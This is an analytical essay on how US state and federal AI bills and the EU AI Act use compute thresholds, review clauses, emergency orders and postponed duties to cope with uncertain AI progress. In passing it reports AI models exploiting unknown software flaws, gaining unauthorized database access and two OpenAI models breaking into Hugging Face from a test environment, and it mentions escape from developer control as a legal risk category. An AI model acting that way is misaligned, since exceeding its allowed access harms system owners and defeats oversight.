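EPA could only lower the cellulosic fuel quota, whereas an AI bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would let an official raise, but not lower, the threshold that determines which AI models it covers. A California law already uses the same threshold. A state department recommends changes every year, in either direction, but only the legislature can make them.

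By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on the most advanced AI models. Members of Congress had introduced bills on the subject, but Congress had enacted only a provision in a defense act that set up a committee on it.

### What a compute threshold counts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. That description is too vague to enforce, so American legislators have looked for something they can count. Most have chosen a compute threshold, usually 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used in training.

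During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Under a common rule of thumb, this takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training material. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, or about 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just over the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A data center that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of full speed.

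The computing threshold is a rough proxy for risk. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, including of causing harm. A developer can also calculate the figure before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. Few companies can afford a training run this large, so the rule does not apply to most of the industry.

A threshold based on training compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability as training methods improve. It also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to answer a question, which can improve the answer considerably.

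President Biden used the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded. Legislators have kept copying it, in California in 2025 and in Congress as late as July 2026.

### Findings that cite experts

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in California on September 29, 2025. The text in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, opens with 16 findings. In one of them, the legislature credits an expert working group with "sound principles" for AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the group's advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, added provisions to it that drew on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

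In the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular legislation and noted that experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are. The legislature's finding is accurate because it credits the group only with principles, not with endorsing the bill.

In another finding, the legislature forecasts that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The forecast is in the enacted text but not in its operative part. It has no date, and the word "may" makes it almost impossible to disprove. It is still useful because it shows that the legislature thought its own law might prove too narrow.

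Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues relied more heavily on expert authority in their U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before their release. Its findings cite the Defense and State departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, along with senior officials at the Energy Department, Argonne National Laboratory and two security agencies. According to the bill, all of them had "underscored" that advanced AI poses risks to national security, including by helping people to develop weapons. In another finding, the senators predicted that terrorists or hostile states "could one day" use advanced models to cause widespread harm.

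Findings of this kind record that somebody gave a warning, which stays true even if the danger never appears. In court, they could help show that Congress had evidence for its prediction, as *Turner* requires. But a list of agencies does not include the evidence itself, so nobody could use it to check whether the reasons for the law still hold. Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

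The main House bill, by contrast, has no findings. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has nine sections, and the definitions come directly after the short title.

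The omission is a minor problem for the sponsors, since Congress does not normally have to make findings. The drafters also put the words "in interstate or foreign commerce" in several definitions, which ties the bill to the commerce power without a finding. The lack of findings could matter if a developer argued that being forced to publish reports violated its freedom of speech, because the government would then have to draw its evidence of danger from hearings and committee reports.

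### California's yearly review

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

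A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

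By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions. It has to consider five things:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of industry, academics and others
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

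The department sends its recommendations to the legislature and cannot change anything itself. If the legislature ignores them, the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold stays in force. Under the law's one small update power, the state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of California's.

The department's instructions fit badly with the legislature's own forecast that models behind the frontier would become dangerous. The law tells the department to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading models come to need a hundred times as much computing, a department that follows this instruction should recommend a higher threshold. The higher threshold would exclude models just above 10<sup>26</sup>, which would be behind the frontier by then but no less capable than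 before.

The governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" on November 18, 2026, six weeks before the first recommendations were due (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The headline does not mention the definitions, and it is unclear whether the next steps included the department's recommendations.

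The review has more evidence to draw on than it would have had a year earlier. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on the law's first year co-written by one of the working group's leaders, reports that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The paper argues that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the companies' disclosures should give legislators better evidence for the next law. On that view, getting useful reports from companies matters more than the exact threshold.

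### What the working group said about thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advised policymakers to decide first what a policy should achieve and then choose a threshold that serves that goal. The threshold might be based on the number of users instead of the amount of computing. They also wanted a way to adapt thresholds over time by changing the numbers and, where necessary, replacing the measure.

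SB 53 partly follows this advice. The Department of Technology may recommend changing the measure as well as the number, but the legislature still has to pass a bill to make each change.

The report also contains an unintended example of the problem. Its list of noteworthy frontier models in March 2025 includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far more than developers were using at the time. The legislature's definition depends on the amount of computation used in training, so it almost certainly leaves out this model, which the experts whom the legislature cited considered "frontier" because of what it could do.

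### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and adds thresholds for revenue and AI spending. A large developer is one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Every frontier developer would have to report on new models and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a risk framework and a yearly outside audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed inspection body, which would report on them at least every six months.

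Section 3(f) contains the update power. It would belong to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill would create:

1. At least every two years, the Under Secretary reviews the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, decides whether an increase is warranted, and publishes the decision with reasons.
2. To make an increase, the Under Secretary proposes a regulation and takes public comments.
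3. The new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation appears.

Congress imposed the same 180-day wait on changes to the computer export limit in 1997. The wait would do less damage here, because a developer that no longer belonged under the rules would have to keep filing reports for six more months but could still sell its product.

The Under Secretary's power to raise the thresholds but not lower them is harder to defend. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations.

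The power guards against a repeat of the problem with the computer export limit. It does not address smaller models becoming dangerous, as California's legislature predicted they would. Read literally, the section would not even let an official reverse an increase that went too far, like the 2002 increase in the export limit.

One argument for the restriction is that a small company could be sure no agency would extend the rules to it, while Congress could still lower the threshold by passing another law. But Congress would have to act quickly in the situation where delay would be most dangerous.

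The bill is more flexible about methods than about numbers. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for risk frameworks every year. An inspection body would lose its license if "evolution of technology" made its methods obsolete.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan in June. That draft was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares the four texts that use 10<sup>26</sup>.

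| | Findings | Review of the threshold | Who can change it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (December 2024) | Five, citing named agencies and officials | At least every two years | Congress | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | 16, citing the working group | Every year | California's legislature | In force |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | One, on the need for uniform federal oversight | Every year from 2028 | Congress | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
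| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | None | At least every two years | The Under Secretary, upward only; otherwise Congress | Pending in the House |

### Emergency orders with short lives

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from training, releasing or using a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would expire unless the Secretary acted again:

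1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
4. While the provisional order is in effect, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days.
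5. The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time based on the facts at that date.

If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order. That is a tight schedule for a written finding about a technical danger.

Because the terms are short, neither Congress nor the Secretary has to predict how long a danger will last. Justice Holmes's approach to the Washington rent controls was similar, but there a landlord had to sue to raise the question of whether the danger had passed. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to justify each extension even if nobody asked. Renewals could still become routine, as they did with the internet tax ban, but the Secretary would have to publish the order, with redactions if necessary, and send the reasons to Congress.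 The developer could also challenge a final order in court.

The power depends on the compute threshold. If training had used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Secretary could not use this section, however dangerous the model turned out to be, unless the developer had derived it from a model already under an order. A threshold that is too high therefore does more harm here than in a reporting rule, because it might leave the government with no quick way to act in an emergency, whereas a missed report delays information.

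### Preemption, for three years or for good

The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Its finding described AI development as a matter of national economic significance that required "uniform Federal oversight", and made no prediction. The ban would have expired on the same day as the federal rules on transparency and inspection. Unless Congress acted, states could then have enforced their own laws again.

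Congress would have been better prepared for this deadline than for most of those in the internet tax ban. The draft also required yearly recommendations on the definitions from January 2028. If Congress had enacted the draft in mid-2026, it would have received two sets of recommendations before the expiry in 2029. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group nevertheless said the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

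The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, covering only public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. Obernolte and Trahan removed the time limit on AI preemption in seven weeks, before either house had voted on it, whereas Congress took more than 17 years to make the internet tax ban permanent.

A permanent law would let developers plan for one set of rules and keep the federal safety duties from lapsing by accident if Congress deadlocked. But the sponsors gave up the only provision that would have forced Congress to reconsider the law, and the bill's main number can be changed in only one direction.

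The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names three state bills, SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which have become law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as oversight laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The bill is less clear than the summary. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. If the sponsors' reading prevailed, California would have little left to revise in its yearly review. SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law.

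None of this was close to taking effect in December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act appears not to have had a floor vote since then. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

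### Forecasts that the government would have to score

The June draft also contained a plan for improving forecasts, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Section 252 would have required the Labor Department to choose at least 15 occupations where closer study of AI's effects would be valuable. Every year, the department or another body it selected would have forecast employment in each for the next two, four and eight years.

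Each forecast would normally have been a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the true figure should fall inside it about 60 percent of the time. The department would later have scored the forecasts with a "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The draft does not name a rule, but one that would fit adds the width of the range to five times the distance by which the true figure falls outside it, with lower scores being better.

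A forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 jobs would score 20,000 if the true number were 104,000. If the true number were 114,000, which is 4,000 above the range, the score would be 20,000 plus five times 4,000, or 40,000. A more cautious forecast of 80,000 to 120,000 would score 40,000 in both cases. Higher scores are worse, so this method would penalize wide ranges as well as errors.

The department would also have compared its forecasts with simpler benchmarks, such as a continuation of past trends or an AI model's predictions. None of the older laws on nanotechnology, vehicles or fuel required officials to check their predictions in this way. If Congress had asked for ranges and scores in 2007, it would have quickly learned how unreliable the cellulosic fuel projections were.

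The schedule could have required the department to score only one year's worth of its eight-year forecasts, the longest it made and the ones a legislator would most want to check. The duty to forecast would have ended five years after enactment, and the duty to score after ten. If officials had used all the time allowed, the first report would have appeared about 14 months after enactment, and its eight-year forecasts would have run out about nine years and two months after enactment. The second report's would have run out after the scoring duty ended. The department would also have graded work done largely by its own staff, and could have adjusted the results for wars, recessions and pandemics.

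Section 253 would have added a prize competition, run by the National Science Foundation, for accurate short-term forecasts about AI and jobs. Questions could have covered scores on AI tests, the share of companies using AI, or layoffs, with a new round at least every six months. The draft authorized $6 million for the competition and $18 million for the occupational forecasts. Neither would have changed any legal duty automatically, but both would have given Congress a record to help it judge which forecasters to trust.

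### A ban defined by capability

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The definition covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison.

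This definition does not depend on a forecast about dates or computing. It would apply in the same way whether superintelligence was two years away or forty, and a more efficient training method would not take a model outside it. It would also avoid the gap in the FRONTIER Act, where a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

The ban would still depend on a forecast, because a developer would have to predict before training whether the finished system would be illegal, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability" is also unclear. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, so the ban presumably concerns general ability, and someone would have to decide how much of it makes a system illegal. The other half of the definition, an ability to destroy humanity, is even harder to test, because testers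 could only infer it from much smaller experiments. Vague wording was one reason the Supreme Court struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act, which also threatened people with prison.

The pause would work as a trigger, since it would end when the new department issued its rules. A slow department could prolong it, just as unprepared households could have prolonged analog television. Supporters might well accept a longer pause, because they consider it safer.

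Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### The steering committee in the defense act

Congress has enacted one relevant provision, a requirement in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 that the Defense Department set up a steering committee on advanced AI. As with the nanotechnology studies of 2003, lawmakers asked for advice about a technology whose future they could not predict. The provision was still law in December 2026.

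A committee inside the Defense Department is mainly concerned with what AI means for the military, so it is no replacement for the independent Office of Technology Assessment. Because the committee has no authority over private developers, a wrong forecast by it would not change what any AI company has to do.

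## The EU AI Act: thresholds, delegated powers and postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the Pentagon's steering committee, imposes duties on private companies, and it gives officials more ways to correct a wrong forecast than the American AI laws do. Legislators have already had to correct two forecasts themselves. The Commission wrote its first draft on the assumption that every AI system would have a particular purpose, which general-purpose models disproved during the negotiations. Legislators then adopted the final text on the assumption that technical standards and national regulators would be ready by August 2026, but they were not.

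### Rules for uses, then rules for models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, amend and adopt them. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. For example, software that screens job applicants could face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

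The drafters designed these categories of use to stay stable as the technology changed, but the categories worked only if each system had an intended purpose, such as health care or education. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, explains why general-purpose models did not fit. The same model can make a medical diagnosis (a high-risk use), write a story (a low-risk use) and produce software whose risk depends on the application. The structure of the Commission's proposal relied on a wrong forecast of what form AI would take, but it was changed before the proposal became law.

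Negotiators filled the gap in stages, according to Uuk and to dates from European Sources Online:

- In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, and others warned in a public consultation that the draft had no answer to general-purpose AI.
- In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. France took up the idea in 2022.
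- On December 6, 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that included some duties for providers of general-purpose systems.
- On June 14, 2023, Parliament adopted its own position, with tiered rules for the underlying models.
- On December 9, 2023, the two sides reached a deal. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

Lawmakers therefore added Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, to the rules on uses. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to developers who build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source providers have only the last two duties, unless their model presents "systemic risk", the act's term for the danger from the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack.

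Schrepel reads this history as a failure of the original design. The 2021 categories could not have been interpreted to cover a general-purpose model, so legislators had to replace part of the act's foundation, which they could do only because they had not yet adopted the act. Uuk sees the same history as a process that adapted in time. People had spotted the problem more than a year before ChatGPT, and legislators then created rules and an office to keep them up to date. The detailed guidance went into a voluntary code of practice, which officials can revise without amending the law.

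The dates support Uuk on one point, since the Council could hardly have invented its position in the few days after ChatGPT appeared, whereas Schrepel credits Parliament with the response. But Uuk works for the institute that gave the early warning and helped to shape the provisions, so he has a reason to think well of them. Schrepel is right about the timing. If the Council and Parliament had finished in mid-2022, they would have needed another law to add the chapter, because the Commission can change only non-essential parts of an act by itself. The negotiations were slow enough that they could add it before the act passed, though nobody had planned this.

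### Who counts as a systemic risk

The act uses a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. Under the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training cost tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk.

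Passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which officials and companies can correct one model at a time:

1. If training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore presents systemic risk.
2. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the argument must rest on what the model can do.
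3. If the provider fails to prove its case, the Commission rejects the argument and the stricter duties apply, under the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.
4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria.
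5. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it.

A threshold that is somewhat wrong therefore does less harm under the AI Act than in California's law or the FRONTIER Act, where a model below the line falls outside the rules. But the error is more likely to be corrected when a harmless model is above the line, because its company has good reason to contest the model's status. No company has a reason to ask for stricter duties, so correcting the status of a dangerous model below the line depends on someone in Brussels noticing it.

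### Changing the number and the lists

To correct the rule itself, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a regulation that amends non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Although "shall" makes this a duty, the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

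Unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can move the threshold up or down, and it can also add other thresholds. The instruction to follow the state of the art does little to help it choose a direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford to pass 10<sup>25</sup> and the Commission wants to single out the most advanced models. If the Commission raised the threshold for that reason, the presumption would stop applying to some models even though they were no safer than before.

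Article 97, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets out the procedure. After the Commission notifies them of a delegated act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Either can block the change by objecting, whereas Congress could stop an increase in the computer export limit only by passing a new law.

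The Commission received this power for five years from August 1, 2024. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, and either can revoke it at any time. Unlike a provision with an ordinary sunset clause, the power continues if legislators do nothing.

Article 7 lets the Commission amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission may add or modify a use if it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 7(3), it may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Article 97 includes Article 7(3) among the delegated powers. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Network Law Review), Schrepel wrongly writes that the Commission has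 the power to add uses "but not to remove them".

The list can therefore shrink, although the second condition may make removals rare. The Commission cannot add a whole new area, so if AI became dangerous in an unlisted field, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the act.

Under the review clauses in Article 112, the Commission must assess the high-risk list and the list of banned practices every year. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, it must also report on wider questions, including whether the high-risk list needs new areas, by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that. The yearly assessment of banned practices leads only to a report, because the Commission has no delegated power to change that list.

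Schrepel assessed eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria for adaptability and found that, under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. He compares the laws to an immune system that detects pathogens but cannot make antibodies. The comparison fits the yearly review of banned practices well, but it fits Article 51 less well because the Commission can replace a threshold it finds outdated.

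By December 2026 the Commission had made little use of these powers:

| Provision | What it allows or requires | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Raise, lower or add thresholds | Apparently none; the figure was still 10<sup>25</sup> in late July |
| Article 52 | Designate a model below the threshold | No known designation |
| Article 7 | Add, modify or remove high-risk uses | None; the article does not apply yet |
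| Article 112(1) | Review both lists every year | Report published in May 2026 |
| Enforcement powers | Demand information, test models, impose fines | First information requests sent on August 24, 2026 |

The date for the threshold comes from the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 27. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent the information requests three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect.

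The postponement of the high-risk rules, which was meant to help companies, also delayed Article 7, the main tool for correcting the list. Article 7 belongs to the same part of the act, so it now applies only from December 2, 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* notes. That leaves about 20 months before the Commission's five-year power first comes up for renewal.

The European Commission's May 2026 report called the act "flexible and future-proof", but the only substantive addition to either list came from legislators. They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems are meant for this or lack reasonable safeguards. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council said they acted because such systems had spread since 2024, and they cited the yearly review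 duty. The Commission's report almost certainly did not prompt the change, because negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the amending law on May 7, 13 days before the report's date.

### Does training compute still measure capability?

When the negotiators chose the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, developers were improving their models mainly through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Larger pretraining runs produced better models fairly predictably. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that this link was weakening and that laws built on it could become less effective while AI continued to improve.

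Developers had turned to two other ways of making models more capable. One is later training, which includes rewarding a model for correct answers. The other is giving a finished model more computation to work through a problem before it replies.

The act counts the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which on an ordinary reading includes the stages after pretraining. But the total gives every operation equal weight, although a modest amount of well-chosen later training can improve a model more than the same number of operations spent on pretraining.

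Caputo observes that computation at the time of use does not count toward the threshold unless one reads "training" very broadly. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it needs about 10<sup>16</sup>, a hundred times as many, and the extra reasoning can determine whether it solves a hard problem. The model's legal total stays the same, although a billion of the longer answers would use as much computation as the training threshold.

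Small reasoning models show the problem most clearly. QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model that California's advisers counted as frontier, would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's lower threshold. Caputo put the figure for leading models at around 15 trillion.

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit. The threshold has a weakness whichever side was right, because two models with the same total training compute can differ greatly in ability, even if larger pretraining runs still produce better models. Training compute remains a reasonable way to separate companies with enormous budgets from everyone else, but it is a poor way to rank models near the threshold.

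Article 51 also covers any model that technical evaluations show to have high-impact capabilities, even if it falls below the compute threshold. Those evaluations require staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had more than 125 employees in July 2026, by Uuk's count, and its evaluation unit had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Caputo expected the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited staff need a cutoff to decide which models to examine.

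Regulators also need to hear about problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only in August, so the episode is not a fair test of them, but it shows how heavily designation depends on what companies choose to disclose.

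### Standards and regulators that were not ready

When legislators set dates in the act for the duties on high-risk systems, they relied on a forecast that European and national institutions would finish the preparatory work in time. European standards bodies had to write technical standards explaining how to meet the act's broad requirements, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply. Each member state had to appoint authorities to supervise the rules.

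In November 2025, nine months before the first date, the European Commission (2025) proposed an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have replaced the dates with a trigger. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that companies would have had six or twelve months to comply once the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case the guidance never came. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept only the final dates. The original dates below are from artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024), a reference site on the act.

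| Type of system | Original date | Proposed trigger | Final date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | Six months after confirmation, or December 2, 2027 if earlier | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, or August 2, 2028 if earlier | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

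The official reasons are in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law and its closest equivalent to legislative findings. The European Parliament and Council said that delays in preparing standards and designating national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The substitutes for missing standards, such as common specifications written under the Commission's authority, were also late. Good evidence supports the claim about authorities. Member states had until August 2, 2025, to name a single point of contact for market supervision, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so, according to 高.

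Mondaq's *Recent amendments to the EU AI Act* reports that European industry leaders had also lobbied persistently for a delay, arguing that the rules would hold them back against American and Chinese competitors. Besides changing the timetable, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, a change that late standards do not explain. A tool used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. Euronews (2026) describes the dispute as one between "smart course-correction" and "quiet deregulation", and the amending law contains some of both.

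The strongest objection to the postponement is that it lets more systems avoid the high-risk requirements. The act exempts a high-risk system that is already on sale when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. One unit is enough to qualify the whole type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches a month later must meet them all. The exemption was in the original act, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to use it. Many AI products change often, which will limit the benefit. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.

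California was late with its rules for driverless cars, and the public could not use the cars until the rules existed. In the EU, companies may sell high-risk systems while the standards are unfinished, so the delay postpones protection rather than sales. A legislature that is unsure when its regulators will be ready has to decide who should bear the consequences if they are late.

The Commission can amend the compute threshold itself, but to change the dates it had to ask Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. This took eight months, and the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Companies therefore had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed at the last moment, and the delay was least useful to those that had already spent heavily on preparing.

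Fixed dates are easier to plan for than a trigger that the Commission controls. The proposed trigger had a final date, unlike America's digital television law, so it could not have postponed the duties forever. Legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start when they rejected it. If the standards had been ready in January 2027, the rules for listed uses could have applied that July.

The December 2027 start date also rests on a forecast that the supporting measures will be ready by then. Under the recitals, the Commission should have them ready "in due time", but if standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless Parliament and the Council pass another postponement. One piece of guidance, on how companies should monitor their systems after sale, is due on September 2, 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. The Commission had proposed giving companies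 six months once the support was ready.

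## Legal designs tested against faster and slower AI progress

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems because its institutions worked more slowly than legislators had forecast. Over the same period, AI models improved quickly. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

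### Capability and use move at different speeds

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, and such forecasts have missed in both directions. Car makers who promised driverless cars by 2020 or 2021 were too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, may have been too late on at least one point, although *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) calls the scenario extremely bullish. Jurkovic cites an estimate that by late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had expected in about March 2027.

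Forecasters still disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Jurkovic thinks it could come around early 2028 if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030, and that there are many skeptics.

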